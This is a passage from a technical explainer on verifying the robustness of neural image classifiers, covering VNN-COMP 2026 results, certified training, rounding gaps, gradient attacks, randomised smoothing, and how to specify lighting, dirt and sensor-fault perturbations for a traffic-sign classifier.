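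The choice of networks, however, made the results better. The team used CROWN while training them, which makes them easier to verify than networks trained only for accuracy. It also dropped two of the four CIFAR-100 networks it had used in 2022, leaving two with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Someone with an ordinary classifier of the same size should expect worse results than 80%.

The vision transformers are even smaller. The two networks have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a standard vision transformer, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A transformer splits an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others, and these computations are harder to bound than a ReLU. Even at ε = 1/255, a single brightness step, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided.

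Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer problems safe, taking about a second on each. Nobody could check these answers. The proposers had removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, so the set contained few or no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Since the competition accepts any "safe" answer that no other tool refutes, a program that always answered "safe" would have earned the same perfect score.

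ACT's other results give some reason to doubt its answers on the transformer problems. It proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems safe, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. But most of the transformer problems are probably safe, since a strong attack failed on them. ACT may be right about all of them, but its score of 200 out of 200 on this benchmark is not evidence that it is.

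The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for an engineer. The three networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware, and the two more accurate ones classify over 95% of German traffic signs correctly. The benchmark tests each network on three images at five radii from 1 to 15, evidently measured in brightness steps, for a total of 45 balls. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, and no tool proved any of them safe.

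Measuring the robust radius takes several such queries per image, so timeouts are a bigger problem. Bosman, Berger and colleagues tried to measure how the radius varies across images, but the computation required for complete verification on some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks limited their precision. They also found that for most networks trained on adversarial examples, the radii do not follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Fitting such a curve to the radii of a few easy images is therefore a risky way to estimate the rest.

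### Training a network so that it can be verified

A network can also be trained to be easier to verify, which is called certified training. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each training image. In certified training, the loss also depends on the worst scores that bound propagation allows anywhere in the ball around the image, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow.

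Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with a method called MTL-IBP, which combines two losses:

loss = (1 − λ) · (loss at the worst point an attack finds) + λ · (loss at the interval bounds).

The attack can miss the worst point in the ball, so its loss may be too low. The interval bounds allow combinations of scores that no image produces, so their loss is usually too high. In the earlier two-unit example with ε = 1, a good attack finds the true lowest margin of 0.5, while the intervals give −1.5. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. A larger λ tends to make the network easier to verify but less accurate.

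Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved the whole ball safe. The last column adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, which shows what robust accuracy would be if every undecided ball were safe.

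| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
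| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The verifier reached an answer for 95% of the 60,000 images. It hit the 1,000-second time limit on each of the other 2,994, which took about 35 days of computing in total.

These timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's. But the verifier found counterexamples for nearly the same share of the test set, 10.8% for the wide network and 10.9% for the narrower one. The difference in certified accuracy comes from the undecided images, so the wide network could be more robust than the narrower one or much less robust.

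The loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle than the timeouts, because it is large enough that few engineers would deploy either certified network, however good the proofs. Ordinary training gives well over 90% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at the usual radius of 8/255, both certified networks misclassify more than 42% of unaltered images, and the verifier can prove robustness for little more than a third of the test set.

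The competition result on these networks, 63.3% solved, is lower than 95% because Kaulen deliberately chose hard problems. From each network he drew two problems that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out. So α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 problems with a longer time limit than the competition allowed on average.

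### When a proof does not hold for the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation. Common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, and near 10⁸ the representable numbers are 8 apart. A program that computes 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts 10⁸ from 10⁸ before adding 1.

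Suppose a network's margin is this sum minus 0.5. In exact arithmetic the margin is 0.5 and the classifier is right, but on a machine that adds from left to right it is −0.5 and the classifier is wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake. Graphics processors often choose the order of additions for speed, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

Rounding has already caused problems in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's limits by no more than a small tolerance. This enlarged the ball, so both answers could count as correct when one tool proved the original ball safe and another submitted a point just outside it. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the ball, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output meets the conditions for an error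 only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that answered "safe". Borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this gap in *No Soundness in the Real World* by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and behave differently depending on what they detect. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A verifier that guards against rounding in its own calculations can still be wrong about the deployed network, because that network rounds too.

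Rounding is a smaller problem for someone who trained the network and has no reason to suspect sabotage. It usually moves a trained network's scores by very little, so a proof that the margin stays above 0.01 is much safer than a proof that it stays above zero. Compression is a more serious problem. If engineers convert the weights to 8-bit numbers before deployment, the result is a different network, and the proof must cover the converted version.

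Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. A second, independently written verifier is worth running on any proof that matters.

### Gradient attacks

An engineer who can't get a proof can at least look for counterexamples. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

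1. Pick a starting image in the ball, often at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each input value rises.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or a set number of steps has passed, then restart from another image.

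For the two-pixel network and the image (0.6, 0.4), the gradient is 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. With steps of 0.05, an attack that starts at the image reaches the known counterexample at (0.45, 0.55) in three steps.

Running an attack over a whole test set gives an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 images right and the attack breaks 110 of them, its robust accuracy is at most 74%, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

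How tight the bound is depends on the network. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, uses plain PGD to search for counterexamples and bound propagation without splitting to find proofs. The table compares the number of counterexamples it found with the most that any tool found.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| Certified training | 11 | 11 |
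| TinyImageNet | 35 | 39 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 34 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | 0 | 45 |

The networks in the first three rows are image classifiers trained with bound propagation. On these, the simple attack found nearly all the counterexamples that the best tools found. This comparison overstates how well the attack does, because the best tools also begin with attacks, and counterexamples that are hard for every attack tend to remain among the undecided problems. On SoundnessBench, PGD found none of the planted counterexamples.

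Gradients fail when the margin is flat around the starting point. Take a network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and the margin

1 − 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9.5).

When all ten inputs are 1, the margin is −1. But when the inputs add up to less than 9.5, the unit is off, the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the attack doesn't move. Only about one in 3.7 billion uniformly random starting points has a larger sum. A verifier finds the corner where all inputs are 1 by splitting on the single unit and solving a linear programme for the "on" case.

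The binarised traffic-sign networks may cause a similar problem because they pass values through a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the step. SuperSimple solved none of the 45 traffic-sign problems, while α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among them, most within five seconds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee over a whole ball without analysing the inside of the network, but the guarantee applies to a different classifier. This new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input value in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer.

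Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this averaged classifier keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives its most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability that it gives the second most frequent answer. A normally distributed number has probability p of lying below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The second answer's probability is at most 1 − p₁, so one can set p₂ = 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

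The proof finds the worst case among all networks that give the leading answer with probability p₁, which is a network that splits the space of images along a flat boundary. If the image moves a distance r straight towards that boundary, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. It reaches one half when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). No other network with the same p₁ drops to one half at a shorter distance, so this radius is valid for networks of any size.

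For example, if σ = 0.25 and the network gives the same answer on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, the true probability of that answer is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.989) = 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is invalid.

The number of copies limits the radius. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on p₁ is 0.9931 and the radius is 0.62. If all of 100,000 do, the radius is 0.95. Using 100 times as many copies raises the largest possible radius by about half. Certifying 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion runs of the network. The deployed classifier can use fewer copies per image, but it still has to run the network many times for each one.

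The computing time for smoothing grows only in proportion to the time the network takes to run once, which is why the method works on large photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the dataset VGG16 was built for. The averaged classifier loses accuracy on unaltered images because it has to recognise them through noise. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy further.

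An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is small for a large image. Brightening all 150,528 input values by one step of 1/255 moves the image 1.52 in ℓ2 distance, about three times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the smallest uniform change in brightness that an image file can record.

The same arithmetic explains why smoothing is weak for ℓ∞ balls. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its center, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers only the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. For R = 0.5, this radius is 2.3 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 image and a third of a step for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

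Using a different kind of noise does not remove the difficulty. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if noise guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible network, its typical size per pixel must grow with √d. For large images, that much noise would obscure the picture.

### Sampling and conformal prediction

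The remaining methods draw random images from the ball and give a guarantee about further random draws. They can estimate the share of the ball that is misclassified, but they can't rule out a counterexample.

Conformal prediction is one way to turn such a sample into a guarantee. Suppose someone draws 999 random images from the ball and records the margin for each. The margin of another image drawn the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the probability that it is below all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If the lowest recorded margin is 0.02, one can predict that the next random image's margin will be at least 0.02, and predictions made this way are right at least 99.9% of the time. The 99.9% is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, and the true figure is lower for a sample whose lowest margin happens to be unusually high.

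The method only needs to run the network, so the amount of computation it needs hardly depends on the architecture. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, offer it alongside ordinary verification. NNV's developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

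The competition's results tables do not separate the two kinds of answer, so a reader can't tell from them which of NNV's 93 "verified" problems on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet in 2026 were proved. SobolBox also reports problems as safe, after spreading sample points evenly over the allowed set and then searching near the extremes. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu, and none turned out to be wrong. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and the tool's method of placing points handles at most 21,201, far fewer than a 224 × 224 photograph has.

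Sampling can miss errors that worst-case search finds in the same ball, because random changes to many input values mostly cancel out. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images might have a margin of 0.1 at the centre of the ball and 3,072 weights that all have size 0.01. At ε = 8/255, fewer than one random draw in 10²¹ would make the classifier wrong, so no feasible sample would contain an error. A gradient attack can lower the margin by 0.96 in one step, which is more than enough to cause an error.

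## Deciding which input changes matter for the task

Even if a verifier could compute exact robustness over every norm ball, the balls usually tested would leave out many ordinary changes. For example, adding 0.1 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the picture a little brighter, and nobody would name a different object. The ℓ∞ distance is 25.5/255, which is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255 and almost thirteen times the smaller radius of 2/255.

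An ℓ∞ ball is a worse fit for dead pixels. Turning one white pixel black moves the image an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so a classifier that was robust over it would have to give every image the same label. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. A plain grey image with every value at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every other image, so no classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5 around both an image it labels cat and one it labels dog. A small ℓ0 ball works well for a few dead pixels, but it excludes brightness changes because they alter every pixel.

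### Why a larger ball does not help

Enlarging the ball until it includes every ordinary change fails if some harmful change is smaller than some harmless one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ImageNet, a photograph labelled "tennis ball". A nearly imperceptible change to the photograph has an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while a change that removes the tennis ball, leaving a strawberry, has an ℓ2 size of 23.2.

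They concede that the case is ambiguous, because the original photograph shows two objects. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two more examples. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changes it by 22. Random noise of the same size leaves both animals in the image.

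This happens because ℓ2 distance does not depend on where in the picture the changes are. Turning a patch of 13 × 13 colour pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 22.5, and the patch may cover the whole object. A change of the same size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph moves every value by 0.058, which looks like faint grain if the directions are random.

Tramèr and colleagues show that one radius then cannot rule out both kinds of error. For the tennis ball:

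- If ε is below 23.2, the ball leaves out the imperceptible change, and the classifier may get it wrong.
- If ε is 24.3 or more, a robust classifier has to answer "tennis ball" after the tennis ball has gone.
- Between the two values, both problems occur.

A better distance would avoid this, but they prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone with one labelled example per class could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

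The same conflict arises on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the harmless brightening of 25.5/255 also includes pictures that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues (2018) in which crafted ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people.

Tramèr and colleagues use the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for an altered input whose correct label has changed but whose predicted label has not. To make such examples from 100 MNIST digits, a program found the closest training image of another class to each digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the perturbation limit ε allowed. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of the images at ε = 0.3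 and 37% at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers, editing images by hand, succeeded on 88% at ε = 0.4.

They tried these images on a network proven to keep the right label for at least 87% of test images under any change within ε = 0.4. On the 100 images the program made at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 handmade images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even on images where it ought to change.

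A classifier can be very robust in ℓ∞ distance and still miss a change that a person can see. Suppose it first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 almost never flips one. But thresholding also erases a visible new stroke drawn at brightness 0.4 on the black background. Jacobsen and colleagues show a one and a four that become identical after thresholding.

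These results are stronger evidence against using large balls than small ones. A radius of 0.4 is above the usual 0.3 for MNIST, and few other datasets allow networks to be robust at such large radii. A change within a radius of 8/255 hardly ever alters what a photograph shows. Still, Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST networks trained to be robust at radii below 0.1 did worse on invariance-based examples than a network without such training.

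### Whether resistance to attacks carries over to ordinary changes

Training against attacks might make a classifier more robust to dirt and weather, even where no proof covers them. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested this with ResNet-18 networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one network on ordinary images, four with images altered by different gradient attacks, and one with images altered by ten common changes. They divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on unaltered ones, so a score of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy.

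| Change to the test images | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD attacks | Trained on ten common changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Average of all ten common changes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| PGD attack using the network's own weights | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

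Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to common changes are independent. Their averages support this, but the effect of training on attacks varied with the type of change. It helped a lot with noise and blur but made the network worse at handling contrast, brightness and shifts, so it would have been harmful for a camera that mostly has to cope with changing light. The network that coped with all ten common changes was almost as defenceless against PGD as the ordinary one.

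The 0.97 is inflated because the test used the same ten changes as the training. When Laugros and colleagues left noise out of the training and kept the other nine changes, the score on noise was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for ordinary training, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The training method also affects how closely resistance to attacks tracks resistance to other input changes. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, compared 20 networks on CIFAR-10. Adding noise and standard image alterations to the training data improved resistance to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts. Changing the loss function made the networks much more resistant to attacks but left them about as vulnerable to other changes. An engineer therefore can't infer one kind of robustness from the other and has to test for the kind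 that matters.

### When a ball is still the right choice

The experiment that left out noise also supports the case for norm balls. A list of changes only protects against those that somebody thought to include. A proof at 8/255 covers every combination of effects that moves no pixel value by more than eight brightness steps, whatever their causes. For example, it covers three steps of extra light, four of sensor noise and one of rounding occurring together, even if nobody considered that combination.

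A norm ball is also appropriate for modeling an attacker who controls the pixels, such as someone who edits pictures to get them past a content filter, because the edits don't have to resemble natural changes such as fog or rain.

Whether to test against a norm ball or a perturbation family depends mostly on what changes the input, and where. If an attacker can edit the file between the camera and the network, a norm ball fits. If nobody can access the file and the concern is changes in lighting, dirt and position, a perturbation family fits better, because these changes are large but follow a pattern. A sticker on a road sign fits neither a small ℓ∞ ball nor a family with two or three parameters, because the attacker chooses both its position and its design.

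One can also combine the two by putting a small ball, say of radius 1/255, around every image in a family. This covers rounding and small errors in the simulated change, but it makes a proof harder because every pixel can again vary independently.

### Listing conditions and faults

An engineer has to choose which families of perturbations to test. For example, a delivery van that works day and night in a region with cold winters might have a camera behind its windscreen. A detector crops traffic signs from the camera's images, and a classifier names each sign.

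The list starts with the operating conditions. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), a standard on proving the robustness of neural networks, requires clearly defined attributes for the set of inputs a network should handle, and recommends bounds on them. "Rain of up to 10 mm an hour" meets this requirement, but "bad weather" is too vague. For the van, the attributes would include the height of the sun, street lighting, rain, visibility, speed, and the distance and angle to the sign.

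ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical testing (ISO, 2025), describes two ways to get from these attributes to a list of changes. Working from the top down, engineers break the environment into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and derive the changes that each part can cause. Working from the bottom up, they start from failures in field data and look for kinds of change that nobody had listed. The van needs both, because engineers working from the top down will think of rain and dusk, but probably not of the streak left by a worn wiper or the reflection of a parking permit. They will find these in field data, but only after they have caused trouble.

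Sensor faults need a separate list. Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, catalogue the ways a vehicle camera can fail and provide software that produces the corresponding images. The lens can crack, ice over or collect dirt and condensation. The sensor can develop dead pixels or bands, and the image processor can stop removing noise or reconstructing colours properly. The catalogue helps an engineer avoid missing a fault, but the engineer also needs error logs and records of returned cameras to estimate how often each fault occurs in this van's camera.

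Laugros and colleagues reduced 17 changes to ten. They dropped coarser brightness steps and JPEG compression because these barely affected their ordinary network. They also kept only one of three kinds of noise and one of four kinds of blur, since training on one kind protected against the others. Keeping them all would have let noise and blur dominate the average. They think ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, has this problem, with three kinds of noise, four of blur, and no shifts or rotations.

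These cuts are risky for a safety test. A change that was harmless to one network may hurt the next, and an engineer who sets a separate limit for each change does not need a balanced average. A better reason to drop a change is that it can't happen. Vertical flips made the list of ten because parts on a production line can lie upside down, but the van will hardly ever encounter an upside-down sign.

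### Setting the ranges

Each change needs a minimum and a maximum strength. Laugros and colleagues raised the strength gradually, setting the minimum where the ordinary network's accuracy began to fall and the maximum where the picture became visually disturbing to people. This method is quick, but the minimum depends on one network, and the maximum is unrelated to the conditions in which the camera will be used.

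Measurements are a better basis for deciding which changes to test. For brightness, the engineer can compare recordings of the same signs over a year. Daylight varies by a factor of thousands between noon and dusk, but the camera's exposure control removes most of that variation, so the engineer should measure brightness in the images that the network receives. For position, the engineer can draw boxes around signs by hand and measure how far the detector's boxes differ from them. Photographs of windscreens at the end of each shift show how much dirt collects.

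The largest value in a small sample is usually too low a limit. Suppose the engineer wants 95% confidence that the largest recorded value exceeds 99.9% of the values the fleet will encounter. With n independent recordings, the probability that none falls in the top 0.1% is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from a single drive amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent recordings. If recordings are scarce, the engineer can apply a safety factor to the largest value, but choosing its size requires judgement.

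### Checking that the correct answer survives

A measured range of changes can include images whose correct label has changed. Dirt over the first digit of a 130 sign leaves a readable 30, and a small shift of the crop can cut off the same digit. Mirroring turns "keep left" into "keep right". The engineer should therefore have people check images from the ends of the range, where the original label is most likely to no longer apply.

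The experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is a good model for this check. They mixed altered images with unaltered ones, which shows whether people are paying attention. On 98 of their 100 unaltered digits, all the labels agreed. For the van, people should see the same crop as the classifier and have as much time as they like, because the check is whether the image still shows which sign it is. If they name the sign correctly in all of 60 images chosen at random from the end of a range, we can be 95% confident that they would misread fewer than 5% of such images.

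If people fail, shrinking the range makes the test fair to the classifier, but the van will meet dense fog anyway. The required answer should change instead. ISO's draft allows for this, since a system can also be robust by detecting a condition it can't handle and passing control to an operator. With invented but plausible numbers, the van's list might look like this:

| Change | Evidence for the range | Range to test | Required answer |
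|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | A year of recordings | 0.3 to 1.6 times the midday value | The sign's class |
| Position in a 32-pixel crop | Comparison with boxes drawn by hand | Up to 3 pixels each way | The sign's class |
| Dirt on the windscreen | Photographs after each shift | Up to 15% of the sign covered | The sign's class, or "unsure" if dirt hides a digit |
| Dead pixels | Inspection of returned cameras | Up to 5 pixels, or one whole row | The sign's class |
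| Moderate fog | Visibility readings during recordings | Visibility of 50 to 300 m | The sign's class |
| Dense fog | Visibility readings during recordings | Visibility below 50 m | "Unsure", with a warning to the driver |

The test needs a separate limit on "unsure" answers, or a classifier could pass by always giving them. For rows that require the sign's class, "unsure" should count as a failure.

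### Ranking by likelihood and harm

Time for testing is limited, and the changes do not deserve equal shares of it. Schwerdtner and colleagues rank them with a definition of risk from decision theory:

risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ.

Here ρᵢ is the average damage from the network's answers in scenario i, and the weight αᵢ reflects how likely that scenario is. The weights add up to 1. An attack can be one of the scenarios. For example, a city might have regular fog and rain, and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign.

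The damage depends on the kind of error as well as on how many there are. In their driving example, missing a pedestrian in an area that the network considers drivable is worse than missing one elsewhere. For the van, failing to read a sign might count as 1, a wrong speed limit as 2, and a missed stop sign as 10. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| Change | Share of signs affected | Errors in a first trial | Average harm per error | Harm per million signs |
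|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on the sign | 0.01% | 60% | 10 | 600 |
| Dim light | 10% | 0.2% | 2 | 400 |
| Dirt on the windscreen | 2% | 1.5% | 1 | 300 |
| Dead pixels | 0.1% | 3% | 2 | 60 |

Stickers are the rarest change, but they rank first because they cause the worst errors. This ranking depends on their estimated frequency, which is the least certain number in the table. If stickers affect one sign in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, their score falls to 120 and they drop to third place. An attack also has no stable frequency, since it can become common as soon as somebody publishes a design that works.

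The ranking is best used to decide where to measure and test first. A low score is a poor reason to skip testing a change that could cause a serious accident, and a good average should not make up for failing one of the tests. Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 networks using an unweighted average over the scenarios and counted every change of class as equally harmful, so they did not test realistic weights.

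Changes also occur together. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 120 triples, which is usually too many to test thoroughly, so the engineer should start with combinations whose changes share a cause. Suppose dim light affects 10% of signs and dirt affects 2%. If the two were independent, 0.2% of signs would have both. But winter brings both short days and dirty roads, so the true share is probably higher.

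### What current standards require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to this procedure. Its first part, a technical report from ISO (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system can achieve. The report adds that a usable goal must be more specific. Requiring robustness to inputs unlike the training data, for example, is too vague to test.

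The draft of the third part, dated December 2025, is more concrete. ISO would require engineers to:

- specify the changes first, taking the intended domain into account
- set thresholds before the assessment and justify them
- test each change separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations
- collect representative data regularly during operation and repeat the assessment.

The draft also recommends describing and justifying each change's type, variability and intensity. It contains no ready-made list of changes or numerical limits, and it explains that an exhaustive list is impossible because so much depends on the use. This is reasonable, but a manufacturer could follow the procedure with a narrow list and lenient thresholds and learn very little. Reviewers should therefore read the justifications most closely. ISO closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, and the text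 may still change before publication.

For road vehicles, the main standard on this kind of failure is ISO 21448. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (ISO, 2022), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance. A van camera that works as built but misreads a sign in low sun is a typical example of such a risk. Dead pixels from a hardware fault are mainly covered by ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses both kinds of problem for AI components in vehicles. The published edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and a revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

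Aviation is moving in a similar direction. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a machine-learning component must work. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA lists robustness testing among the evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

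## Writing lighting, dirt, shifts and dead pixels as functions

Testing a classifier over a range such as "0.3 to 1.6 times the midday brightness" requires a function T(x, θ) that produces the altered images. The function matters as much as the range, because two reasonable programs for "half the light" can produce clearly different pictures. In the formulas below, clip(v) raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1.

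### Lighting

The simplest function multiplies every pixel value by a gain a and adds an offset b:

T(x, (a, b)) = clip(ax + b).

*DeepXplore* (2017), an early tool for generating test images, models lighting changes using only the offset, which raises or lowers all pixels by the same amount. This is a poor model because a black surface stays nearly black when the light doubles, whereas adding an offset turns it grey.

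A gain is closer, but the numbers in an image file are not proportional to light. Cameras store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more of the 256 available steps. The usual curve is called sRGB. A program can undo it, scale the light and apply it again:

1. Convert each stored value x to linear light, L = ((x + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, or L = x/12.92 if x is at most 0.04045.
2. Multiply by the exposure factor s and clip at 1.
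3. Convert back with x' = 1.055·L^(1/2.4) − 0.055, or x' = 12.92·L if L is at most 0.0031.

| Stored value | After a gain of 0.5 | After halving the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Halving the light multiplies stored values by roughly 0.7, and applying a gain of 0.5 to stored values corresponds to about a quarter of the light. If no values clip, scaling the light and scaling the stored values produce similar families of images, but the same factor changes the brightness by different amounts.

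The common mistake is to measure the range on one scale and apply it on the other. Suppose the van's engineer found the factor of 0.3 by comparing stored values. A mid-grey pixel should fall from 0.5 to 0.15. If the test program uses 0.3 as an exposure factor, the pixel falls only to 0.28, and the test is much milder than intended.

Neither function can recover brightness that the camera did not record. A pixel stored as 1 may have received three times the light needed to saturate it. In that case it should stay white when the light halves, but the program turns it light grey. Source images for a darkening test should therefore have few saturated pixels.

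Real cameras also use tone curves that differ from sRGB, so lighting changes are most realistic when applied to the raw sensor data. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rawgment* that changing the brightness and contrast of a finished image can produce pictures that no real lighting would. They trained a person detector with such changes and tested it on very dark and high-contrast scenes. Its average precision, a score for finding people correctly, was 19.3% when they made the changes after a simple tone curve and 40.9% when they made them before it. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because they had tuned the ranges for changes made after the tone curve on a more elaborate camera pipeline, where those changes reached 45.2%.

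Darkening an image also makes it too clean. The noise at a pixel has a variance of about kμ + r, where μ is the pixel's average value, k reflects the random arrival of photons and r comes from the electronics. Multiplying the image by s shrinks this variance to s²(kμ + r), but a real camera in that light would have a variance of ksμ + r. The program has to add the difference,

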